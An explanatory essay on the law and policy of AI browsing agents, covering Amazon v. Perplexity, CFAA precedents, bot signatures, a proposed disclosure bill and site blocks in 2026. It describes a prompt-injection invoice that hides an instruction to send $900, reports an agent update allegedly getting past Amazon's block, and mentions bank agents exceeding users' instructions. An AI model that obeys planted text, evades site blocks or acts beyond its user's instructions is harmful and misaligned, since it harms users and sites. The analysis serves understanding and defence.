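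In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The sergeant's password was valid, but the department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the search did not exceed authorised access, because the sergeant had a right to see the record whatever the reason. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether only a technical barrier such as a password can close the gate, or whether a contract or policy can too.

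The Ninth Circuit then applied the idea of a gate to public web pages. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. LinkedIn sent it a letter telling it to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the court upheld an order letting hiQ continue while the case went on. It reasoned that a page open to anyone with a browser has no gate, so a visitor probably can't be "without authorization" there, even after the owner sends such a letter.

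Under these decisions, whether access violates the CFAA depends mainly on whether the page requires a login. An operator that fetches a museum's public opening hours is unlikely to violate the act, even if robots.txt disallows the page. The same reasoning doesn't cover pages behind a login, such as a museum member's account with an address and a payment card. The cases are less clear about a public page whose firewall blocks one particular visitor. hiQ's reasoning suggests that such a block doesn't make the page private, since everyone else can still open it. But the ruling was preliminary, and courts outside the western states don't have to follow it.

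In Cloudflare's August 2025 test, Perplexity allegedly used a false name to reach pages that had no login, so hiQ is the closest precedent. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, by contrast, was about customers' accounts.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer like Chrome and has an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find a camera on Amazon, it sends a screenshot of the browser window to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, such as which result to open, and the user's browser then requests that page from Amazon. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, which describes Perplexity's appeal brief, Amazon's expert conceded that no requests came to Amazon directly from Perplexity's machines. The brief also states that the Assistant can't log in to an Amazon account by itself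 and that the user has to authorise each purchase manually.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products into its store. Amazon's complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it. The companies agree that Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that identified the Assistant, which would have let Amazon block it, but they dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to escape detection.

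On 31 October, a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of using Comet to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites and told it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later under the CFAA and a similar California statute. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies during a case.

At a hearing in March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that the case was a close call, but she sided with Amazon. Her written order of 9 March found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. *Power Ventures* used the same reasoning. According to Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026), the order kept Perplexity's agents out of the store's protected areas, so it did not stop software from reading public pages. Perplexity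 appealed the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect.

Retailers, airlines, news publishers and digital rights groups filed briefs with the appeals court. One came from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which works on free speech. They feared that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites, as the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) explains. At the hearing in June, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" if the court upheld the injunction, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

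On 4 August the three judges cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the trial court. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

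The judges decided the case on the element of access alone. They had two earlier cases to work from, but neither fitted well. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on authorisation. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court found no access by the maker of a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to its users. Unlike that extension, which only recorded what users received, the Assistant clicks through the store.

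Amazon argued that the Assistant works autonomously under instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity argued, in effect, that the Assistant is only a browser. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout without anyone saying that Apple has accessed the shop's website.

Smith began with the wording of the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" refers to people and organisations. The Assistant, however advanced, is a tool and not a person, so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon. The judges then considered whether Perplexity used the tool to access Amazon. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court had said that access means entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Perplexity received screenshots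 from its users and sent instructions back, and the judges held that those activities "by themselves" are not entry. Instead, the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

The judges also drew support from the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule applies to Amazon's civil claim too, because the statute's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, prosecutors could charge its users with helping. The judges doubted that Congress meant to expose people to criminal charges for shopping with an agent in their own browser.

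Classifying the Assistant as a tool doesn't settle who gained entry, because a hacker who breaks in using a program is still guilty. The absence of direct contact doesn't settle it either. A criminal who infects a stranger's laptop and instructs it to break into a bank is plainly the one breaking in, even though the criminal's own computer never contacts the bank. In Comet's case, by contrast, the person at the laptop asked for the visit, has an account with the shop and can watch what happens. The ruling makes most sense as a decision about who is using the tool, with the path of the requests as evidence. The judges left room for this reading when they declined to say whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gains entry.

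The judges said less about the California statute, which defines access to include "causing input to" a computer. Perplexity's instructions arguably do that, since they determine what the browser sends to Amazon. The judges accepted that the California definition might be broader but held that the user was still the one causing the access, which seems to be the weakest step in the opinion.

Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method and so would spoil the shopping experience. The judges found this too abstract, and weren't sure that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame Amazon. The evidence on security was also thin, as only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

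### The limits of the ruling

Because the decision concerned a preliminary injunction, the judges were predicting that Amazon will probably lose on these statutes, based on the evidence so far. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon's costs count as loss, or whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept.

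Lawyers who commented on the ruling mostly stressed how narrow it was. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warned companies that contract, tort and intellectual property claims are still possible. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result but noted that the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* rather than overruling it.

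In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that if users, rather than Perplexity, are accessing Amazon's store, Amazon might pursue them instead. The judges cited the danger to users as a reason to reject Amazon's theory, but under their own theory only the user accesses the store. A hacking charge seems far-fetched because customers have permission to use their accounts, but a customer who agreed not to use agents may have broken a contract.

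Goldman also recalled that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets in bulk. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, while RMG passed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. A court could reconcile the two results by saying that RMG did more for its customers than Perplexity does. It would then have to decide how much a software supplier must help before it counts as visiting the site itself, and the Ninth Circuit gave little guidance on that.

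### Agents on the operator's servers

The ruling depended heavily on Comet's design, in which only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Agents hosted on their operators' servers contact the site directly.

Meta launched one such agent, Muse, on 8 September, two days before the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a built-in browser that the user can watch. When someone uses Muse to shop on Amazon, the request therefore comes from Meta's computer.

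Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from its Muse agent, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta describes the virtual machine as a dedicated secure computer and says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

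The Ninth Circuit's point about direct contact doesn't help an agent like this. The agent is closer to Power, which also worked inside customers' accounts and carried on after the site told it to stop. If Meta found a way round Amazon's block, the resemblance would be stronger.

Meta could reply that the customer is still the visitor and has only rented a computer to visit with. A copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on the company's machines, gives this argument some support. A New York appeals court held in 2008 that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. The worry about turning shoppers into criminals also applies wherever the software runs. But a Cablevision customer chose each programme, whereas an agent chooses most of its own steps. *Power Ventures* also concerns hacking law rather than copyright, and it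 still binds courts in California. An operator that hosts its agent therefore has a noticeably weaker defence than Perplexity had.

| Where the agent runs | Public page | Page behind a login, after the site has told the operator to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own browser | Probably no violation (*hiQ*) | Probably no access by the operator (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) |
| The operator's servers | Probably no violation (*hiQ*) | Probably a violation (*Power Ventures*), unless a court treats the user as the visitor |

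The table covers only the CFAA, and only in the western states. It shows that two agents can buy the same camera from the same account for the same person, yet the law may treat one operator as an intruder and the other as the supplier of a tool. This gives operators a legal reason to run their agents on users' own devices, where they are hardest for sites to recognise.

Amazon returned to the trial court on 21 September with an amended complaint. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that, it may be able to reopen a ruling that depended on what those servers did. Constantin also notes that Amazon's complaint and its block on Muse both rely more on contract law than on hacking law.

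### Terms of service

Amazon's customers accept its Conditions of Use when they open an account, and the message that Muse users saw referred to that agreement. Perplexity never accepted the conditions as a company, and according to PPC Land, Amazon acknowledged that they bind only its own users. Amazon can close a customer's account or, in theory, sue the customer. To bring a claim against Perplexity based on the conditions, Amazon would probably have to argue that the company induced customers to break them, a tort claim of the kind the Ninth Circuit left open.

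Terms that nobody has clicked on are harder to enforce. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms that were only linked on the bookseller's pages, because nothing showed that the shopper knew about them. A user who knows the terms can be bound without clicking. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio, a web services company, had been collecting contact details from the domain registrar Register.com every day. The Second Circuit held Verio to the terms attached to each reply, which it admitted knowing. An operator whose fetcher opens one page of a museum's site is in a similar position to the shopper, but is closer to Verio's position if it keeps coming back after the museum's lawyer has sent it the terms.

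An agent may also click "I agree" while booking a ticket. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for a person who never reviewed its actions. The user may therefore be bound by terms they have not read, which may include a ban on using AI models.

A contract claim can be more useful to a website owner than a claim under hacking law. Although hiQ fared better than LinkedIn in their dispute over the CFAA, a trial judge found later in 2022 that hiQ had broken the LinkedIn user agreement it had accepted. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it, which ended the case.

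Courts have also limited how far a site's terms can restrict scraping of public pages. In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public pages while logged out. That May, another California judge dismissed a similar claim by X, formerly Twitter. X's users own the copyright in their posts, and the judge held that X couldn't use contract law to give itself a private version of copyright over them. That reasoning would affect any platform that wants to keep agents away from what other people have written, but it matters less to a shop that wants to control who places orders.

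### Trespass

The tort of trespass to chattels protects movable property, including servers, from interference. It is most useful to site owners who object to the load that scrapers put on their servers. In 2000, eBay used it to stop Bidder's Edge, a company that gathered auction listings, from sending around 100,000 requests a day. These requests were only about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but the judge reasoned that others would do the same if the court allowed it.

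California's Supreme Court made trespass claims of this kind harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. Intel lost because the messages had neither damaged its computers nor stopped them from working properly, and the court did not count the annoyance they caused. By this standard, a fetcher that reads one page commits no trespass. A crawler that takes a museum's site offline probably does, if the museum can show which operator sent the requests. The standard is hardest to apply when ten operators together overload a server that could have handled the requests from any one of them.

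Reddit sued Anthropic for breach of contract and trespass in a California state court in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic's robots had visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so. Anthropic disputes the claims. The suit is mainly about training and includes no CFAA or copyright claim. A CFAA claim would have been difficult because Reddit's pages are mostly public, and a copyright claim would have been difficult because users own what they write. Reddit's contract claim faces a problem similar to the one that defeated X.

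### Getting past technical barriers

Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress had DVD encryption in mind. The section appeals to site owners because they don't have to prove $5,000 of loss, and because a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act. If a chatbot got past a barrier 30,000 times in a day and each request counted separately, the minimum award would be $6 million.

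robots.txt doesn't qualify, according to a ruling of December 2025 in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. The publisher Ziff Davis had argued that OpenAI circumvented a technical measure when its crawler ignored the file. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A visitor who ignores the sign doesn't have to get past anything. The comparison agrees with the robots.txt standard's own wording.

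A robots.txt file can help show that an operator knew the site owner's wishes, which matters in a contract dispute, and in the European Union it may reserve rights against text and data mining. But in the United States, an operator that does nothing more than ignore robots.txt has probably not broken any of the laws described here.

A system that tests each visitor before sending the page is more like a lock. Google's SearchGuard, for example, tries to tell people from robots before showing search results. Google sued SerpApi, which sells scraped search results, accusing it of getting past SearchGuard. The court dismissed the complaint in July 2026 with leave to refile, which means that the complaint as written did not make out a valid claim but a better one might. The dismissal doesn't establish that SerpApi's methods are lawful.

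Google's position is awkward because anyone can see its results without a password, and other people own much of the copyrighted material in them. The statute protects measures that control access to works with the copyright owner's authority, so Google needs to show that SearchGuard reflects those owners' wishes and not only Google's own interest in keeping robots away.

Reddit made a related claim in October 2025, when it sued SerpApi, two other scraping businesses and Perplexity in a federal court in New York. It alleges that the scrapers evaded SearchGuard to take Reddit posts from Google's results, and that Perplexity bought such data. To test this, Reddit created a post that only Google's search crawler could reach. Reddit says Perplexity's answers included the post's contents within hours. The test, which resembles Cloudflare's use of new domains, is good evidence that the text came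 through Google. It doesn't show whether anyone circumvented an access control, as the statute requires. Reddit is also relying on SearchGuard, which belongs to Google and protects Google's pages.

It is also unclear what counts as circumvention by a browsing agent. An agent that runs a site's script and solves its puzzle has done what the site requires of every browser. If the agent instead sends false details about itself so that the site skips the puzzle, its operator has a much weaker case for denying circumvention. Most tests fall somewhere between these two examples, because site operators design them to tell people from programs and an agent passes by behaving like a person.

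### A different definition in the United Kingdom

Perplexity's argument would have been harder to make under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits the Act's basic hacking offence by causing "a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to data in any computer, or to enable somebody else to, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The accused need not have entered the computer that holds the data. Perplexity's servers perform a function each time they send Comet an instruction meant to get the next page from Amazon, so the request's path would matter much less than it did in California.

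A British court would have to focus on authorisation instead. Access is unauthorised under the Act if the person neither controls access to the data nor has the consent of somebody who does. Amazon runs the servers, but the customer has a password and a right to see the account, so Perplexity could argue that the customer's consent is enough. Amazon's letters would make it hard for Perplexity to claim it didn't know Amazon objected. The Act creates crimes but doesn't give websites a right to sue, so a shop in Amazon's position would need to persuade a prosecutor to bring a case or rely on contract law.

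## Identification and refusal: whether an agent must say what it is, and whether a site may turn it away

A site can refuse only the visitors it recognises, so naming an agent makes it easier to turn away. Perplexity chose not to give its shopping assistant a user-agent string that Amazon could have used to block it. In the study of cloaking, most refusals disappeared when the agent identified itself as a browser.

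Much of the argument about identification is about which kind of list sites will end up using. A site can list the agents it refuses and admit all others, but this works only against operators who honestly name their agents. It can instead list the agents it admits and refuse every other program it detects. Operators then benefit from naming their agents, but a student's script or a new company's agent stays out until the site owner adds it.

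### Names, addresses and signatures

Anyone can copy the name in a user-agent string. A second weakness, according to Meunier and Major (2026) in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, is that the string may have to describe the browser as well as name the agent. An agent that drives Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, may need to send Chromium's usual string so that pages display properly.

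Operators can also publish the internet addresses their agents use, which are harder to fake. This suits a company with its own network. A smaller operator usually rents machines from a cloud platform, which owns the addresses. Buying a block of addresses is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from previous use.

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and their document is the main draft of Web Bot Auth, the IETF project under which robots sign their requests. It works like this:

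1. The operator creates a pair of keys, which are long numbers. Its software signs messages with the private key, which stays secret. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.
2. The operator publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
3. A user asks the agent when the museum opens. Before sending the request, the agent's software signs parts of it, including the museum's domain name, the address of the public key and an expiry time.
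4. The request goes out with three extra lines. One contains the signature, one lists what the signature covers, and one gives the address of the key.
5. The museum's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that stands in front of it, fetches the key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits.
6. If the signature is valid, the museum applies whatever rule it has for that address. It might admit the agent, limit its requests or refuse it.

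Google-Agent, which already has a stated name and published addresses, is also trying out Web Bot Auth, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*.

The standard is late. The IETF group was due to deliver its main specifications by the end of April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blog's guide to the protocol, but Meunier and Major were still revising theirs in September. Some operators already sign requests using the format from an earlier draft.

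### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that whoever signed the request held a key published at a particular address. Meunier and Major caution that it shows little else. The museum still doesn't know who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster could buy a domain, publish a key there and send properly signed requests within hours, then buy another domain if the museum blocked the first. The protocol doesn't prevent this because it was designed to help honest operators who want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

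The museum also can't learn anything about the user from the signature. The signature doesn't show that a person asked for the visit, or that the agent understood what the person wanted, since an agent that has misread its instructions can still sign its requests correctly.

Someone who captures a Web Bot Auth signature can sometimes reuse it, so Search Engine Journal goes slightly too far in saying that anyone can fake a user-agent string but nobody can fake Web Bot Auth. A signature that covers only the site's domain name and the key's address stays valid for any page and any type of request on that site until it expires. Someone who captured an agent's request for a museum's opening hours could attach its signature to a ticket order on the same site. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, and the signature in their sample request lasts a little over three hours. An operator can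 reduce the risk by also signing the page's path and the type of request.

### The case for disclosure

*What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) describes how unidentified bots affect publishers. A publisher that receives millions of automated requests may have no easy way to tell whether they come from a search engine, an AI company, a researcher or a business that resells what it collects. Some operators deliberately make this harder by sending an ordinary browser's user-agent string from residential IP addresses. The publisher then doesn't know whom to ask to slow down or who has its articles.

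Agents also behave differently from people in ways that matter to a site. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper by Bryan Becker, makes this argument about agents that run on an operator's servers. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), Becker observes that agents don't get tired, can do many things at once and put up with delays that would make a person give up. Sites assume visitors have human limits when they plan their capacity and, often, their income.

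Signatures also help honest operators by making it harder for others to misbehave under their name. Their users may benefit too. If hundreds of customers reach a shop through the same agent and one of them is abusive, a shop that sees only the agent must either tolerate the abuse or refuse them all. Cloudflare now offers its customers a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

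### The case for anonymity

Some automated visits stop being useful if the site knows who is making them. Suppose a researcher suspects a shop of charging more in some neighbourhoods, so they send requests that appear to come from different places and compare the prices. If every request announced the study, the shop could show them all the same price. Re:Create, a coalition whose argument Brown summarises, says mandatory identification would endanger this kind of reporting. Brown's other examples are security researchers looking for weaknesses, lawyers collecting evidence and companies comparing competitors' prices. These companies have a commercial motive, but shoppers benefit from price comparison, and a shop that recognised the comparison tool could give it misleading prices.

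Users also have an interest in privacy. Someone who opens a clinic's website in a browser doesn't have to explain why, but an agent that had to declare its purpose might reveal that its user was comparing treatments for alcoholism. Even a code that hides the user's name lets a site recognise the same person on every visit, which the site needs to do to act against one account. If every site received the same code, they could combine their records on that person.

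The arguments for identification and for anonymity conflict less if an agent can disclose some facts and withhold others. It can tell a site that it is a program and which company operates it without revealing who the user is or what they want. The site can then limit the agent's requests or complain to the company. The arguments for anonymity are strong for users and small-scale investigators, but much weaker for a company whose product visits millions of sites a day, because such a company has no investigation to protect and can disclose its own name without disclosing its users' names.

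### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915), a bill in the US Congress, would make disclosure a legal duty. Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Nothing further had happened when Brown checked on 23 September. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

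The bill defines a bot as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website, and its examples include clients and user agents, so on a literal reading the definition covers Chrome. A bot is a stealth bot if it doesn't disclose its identity and purpose beforehand. The disclosure has to include what the operator will do with the page's content, such as indexing it, training on it or using it for retrieval-augmented generation.

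Failing to disclose isn't enough to break the law. The bill prohibits using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation. It also prohibits intentionally making a bot look like a human user in connection with a generative AI model, even if doing so causes no harm.

Suppose the researcher studying prices uses an ordinary script that sends two hundred requests while posing as a browser. The script is a stealth bot, but two hundred requests would hardly burden a shop's servers. Damage to the shop's business from a critical article probably wouldn't count either, because the burden rule concerns the manner of access. If a language model operates the browser for the same study, the impersonation rule would seem to apply, because the researcher is intentionally making a bot look human in connection with generative AI.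 Yet the shop receives the same two hundred requests, so it is hard to see why the choice of tool should decide whether the study is lawful.

An agent in the user's own browser is a harder case. It may send the browser's ordinary user-agent string. The operator could deny any intention to impersonate a person, since a person is at the keyboard, but a site owner could answer that the agent is doing the clicking.

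Signing a request doesn't by itself state the agent's purpose. An operator could add a signed line about its intentions, or publish the kind of file proposed in IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft that lets an operator describe its agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. Either would show that the operator had made the statement, but not that the statement was true.

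The bill applies to anyone who deploys a stealth bot, directs one or causes somebody to deploy one. Brown's advice is mainly for companies that pay others to collect data. But a person who tells an agent to check a price has arguably directed it too, and the Ninth Circuit was reluctant to read the hacking statute so broadly that it exposed such people to prosecution. A narrower bill could require operators above a certain volume of traffic to identify themselves, and exempt users and small investigations. Publishers would still learn who was sending most of their automated traffic.

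### The refusals of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, people who used Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, xAI's Grok and an agent from the startup Instinct found that many sites blocked their agents. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026), a French news report, gives several companies' explanations. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge, reports that banks block agents too. InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives the banks' reasons in more detail.

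| Company | What it refuses | Explanation | Other route for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Muse and other outside agents, anywhere in its store | Security, privacy, transparency and its terms of use | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that customers send into its systems | Possible harm to customers | None reported |
| Charles Schwab | Muse, when it tries to carry out transactions | Neither the customer nor Schwab can fully control an agent that has the password | A planned connection that can't move money |
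| Delta | Agents that search for or book flights | It has no partnership or integration that allows this | None yet, though it is studying the technology |
| United | Robots and automated tools | Its terms forbid them | Written permission in advance |
| Yelp | All non-human traffic without a licence | It admits such traffic only under licence | Its paid data-licensing programme |

Users have also reported blocks at Cars.com, Amtrak, Zillow and Pizza Hut. Those reports come mostly from social media, and a failed visit doesn't show that anyone meant to refuse the agent. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) distinguishes security measures, agents mistaken for scrapers and deliberate blocks. The deliberate blocks need dividing further, because a company may be worried about fraud or may not want another company between itself and its customers.

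### Security and prompt injection

Banks have the clearest security reasons for turning agents away. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that unvetted agents were getting into accounts at large US banks. Customers had generally supplied the logins themselves, but some agents appeared to go beyond what their users had asked, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately confirm the detections. A bank can't see what a customer told an agent, so it has to infer that the agent exceeded its instructions or hear it from the customer.

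An agent may exceed its instructions because its model made a mistake or because it followed somebody else's instructions, planted through an attack called prompt injection. Suppose a woman asks her agent to pay a plumber's invoice from her bank account. The invoice contains a line in white letters on a white background saying that the customer must first send $900 to another account to clear a debt. The woman can't see the line, but when the agent opens the invoice, the line enters the model's context with the rest of the page.

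The attack can work because a model receives the user's request and the page's text as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in the sequence reliably separates instructions from material to read, so the model has to infer which is which. Developers train models to ignore commands on web pages. They also scan pages for suspicious text and make agents ask the user before paying. These measures make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

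If the attack succeeds, a visitor who logged in with the right password asks the bank to transfer $900. The hidden text was on the invoice, so the bank had no chance to remove it. A signature wouldn't help, because the operator's agent still signs the request as usual. A shop's own pages could also put its customers' agents at risk, because strangers write the product descriptions and reviews and could include text meant for those agents.

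Keeping agents out of accounts prevents this kind of theft, but less drastic limits on what they can do can prevent it too. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, plans to let outside models connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to use other companies' services. The models will be able to look up balances and help with research, but not transfer money. An injected instruction might still make an agent reveal a balance, but the agent couldn't empty the account through that connection.

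Wurster told Bloomberg TV that Schwab blocks dozens of attempts by agents each week. He took the low number as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their finances. He may be right, but Schwab can count only the agents it detects, and it could easily miss one that runs in a customer's own browser and uses the customer's connection.

### Fraud, commercial interest and accidents

In fraud, unlike prompt injection, the person at fault is the user or someone pretending to be the user. A thief could have an agent try a list of stolen passwords, and a customer could dispute an order by saying the agent misunderstood. Rijo reports Becker as saying that the website usually pays in such cases. Shops' fraud detection tools are also designed for customers who connect directly. When thousands of customers shop through Meta's machines, a shop loses clues such as an unfamiliar device or a sudden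 change of country.

Yelp's reason is commercial, since an agent it turns away can get access if its operator pays. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, calls this "a price list, not a principle". Neely also explains why a company might refuse a harmless agent. After spending twenty years building a relationship with its customers, it doesn't want an intermediary to answer their questions, keep their data and take part of the profit.

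Amazon's motives are probably mixed. Muse logs in to customers' accounts, so Amazon has reason to worry about passwords and payments. But according to 24matins, Muse can't look through the catalogue either, and much of the catalogue is visible without an account, so account security doesn't explain that part of the block. Amazon also develops its own shopping agents (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*). Schwab also introduced its own assistant, Charley, in September, so having a rival product doesn't prove that a company's security reasons are false. Schwab's refusal is more convincing because it is narrower and because Schwab is preparing another way in.

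Walmart seems to be blocking Muse by accident. It is one of Muse's partners and wants to be wherever its customers are, yet Muse has failed on its site too. 24matins suggests that the agent gets stuck at a button that asks visitors to confirm they are human, which looks the same to the user as a refusal. Some people blamed Cloudflare's 15 September change to its default settings, but this is an unlikely cause because the final version of those defaults did not cover agents. Cloudflare says it has no specific data to share.

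### The right to refuse

A site doesn't have to accept an agent just because a customer sent it. The site owner pays for the servers and often for the agent's mistakes, and customers can usually still visit the site themselves. When Delta refuses an agent, the user loses a few minutes booking the flight by hand. Kitson expects refusing agents to have little effect on Amazon's sales, since people mostly use them to research products and then decide for themselves what to buy.

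Meta replies that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. This argument is strongest for people who find a site hard to use, because an agent may be their only practical way to use it. It is also strong when a refusal does more than send the customer back to the website. eBay says it doesn't ban all outside shopping agents, but some users say that it suspended their accounts, according to 24matins. Losing an account with years of sales ratings is a severe penalty for using a tool the site says it may accept.

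Whether a refusal harms competition depends on which site refuses which agents. A museum that turns away every agent harms no rival, but if a dominant shop admitted only its own agent, customers would have to use a different assistant there from the one they use everywhere else. One user claims that Google removed the agent Instinct while the agent was sorting a Gmail inbox. A single complaint proves little, but Google makes agents that compete with Instinct, so similar cases would deserve a regulator's attention.

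Refusal can also strengthen the largest agent companies, so sites that refuse agents to protect their relationship with customers may help create the powerful intermediary they are worried about. Meta has responded to the blocks by signing up partners, including Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. A startup can't easily negotiate with hundreds of retailers. If sites refuse agents by default and admit only partners, users may end up choosing between a few big companies' agents, each able to shop only where its maker has an agreement. Someone who asks Muse for running shoes may then get the best pair that Meta's partners sell, without learning that another shop sells the same pair for less.

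A refusal is therefore easiest to defend when it covers actions that could cause serious loss, applies to every outside agent and leaves the user another way to do the task. Schwab's refusal comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Yelp's does too in one respect, because anyone can pay for access, though a student may not be able to afford a price that suits Meta. Amazon's is harder to defend where it covers pages that anyone can read.

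### Blocking the Internet Archive

Refusals aimed at AI companies also affect organisations that aren't building AI products, such as the Internet Archive, the nonprofit library of saved web pages. In January 2026, Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, found that The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. had begun blocking the Archive. By May, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting its access, according to Nieman Lab figures published in Techdirt. Five of the country's seven largest local newspaper groups owned many of these sites.

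The publishers fear that AI companies will copy their articles from the Archive after being refused at the newspapers' own sites. That is possible, because a rule on a newspaper's website doesn't protect a copy held elsewhere. The Archive has responded by restricting bulk downloads and working with Cloudflare to watch for bots.

The blocks also harm journalists. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering parts of New York State with few working newspapers, relies on the Archive for stories from papers that have closed. Newspapers that block the Archive today may also close, and their websites may disappear with them. More than 200 journalists have signed a petition supporting the Archive.

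Publishers can easily refuse the Archive because they can identify it, while a company scraping under a false name is harder to refuse. Publishers could instead ask the Archive to delay public access to new articles, which would protect recent news. This would be better than blocking collection, which leaves gaps in the historical record because nobody can archive a page after it disappears.

### Standards for admitting agents

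Several groups are working on ways for sites to admit agents. Before admitting one, a site may want to know who operates it, whom it works for and what that person has allowed it to do. Web Bot Auth identifies only the operator, and the proposed agent card adds the operator's own description of the agent.

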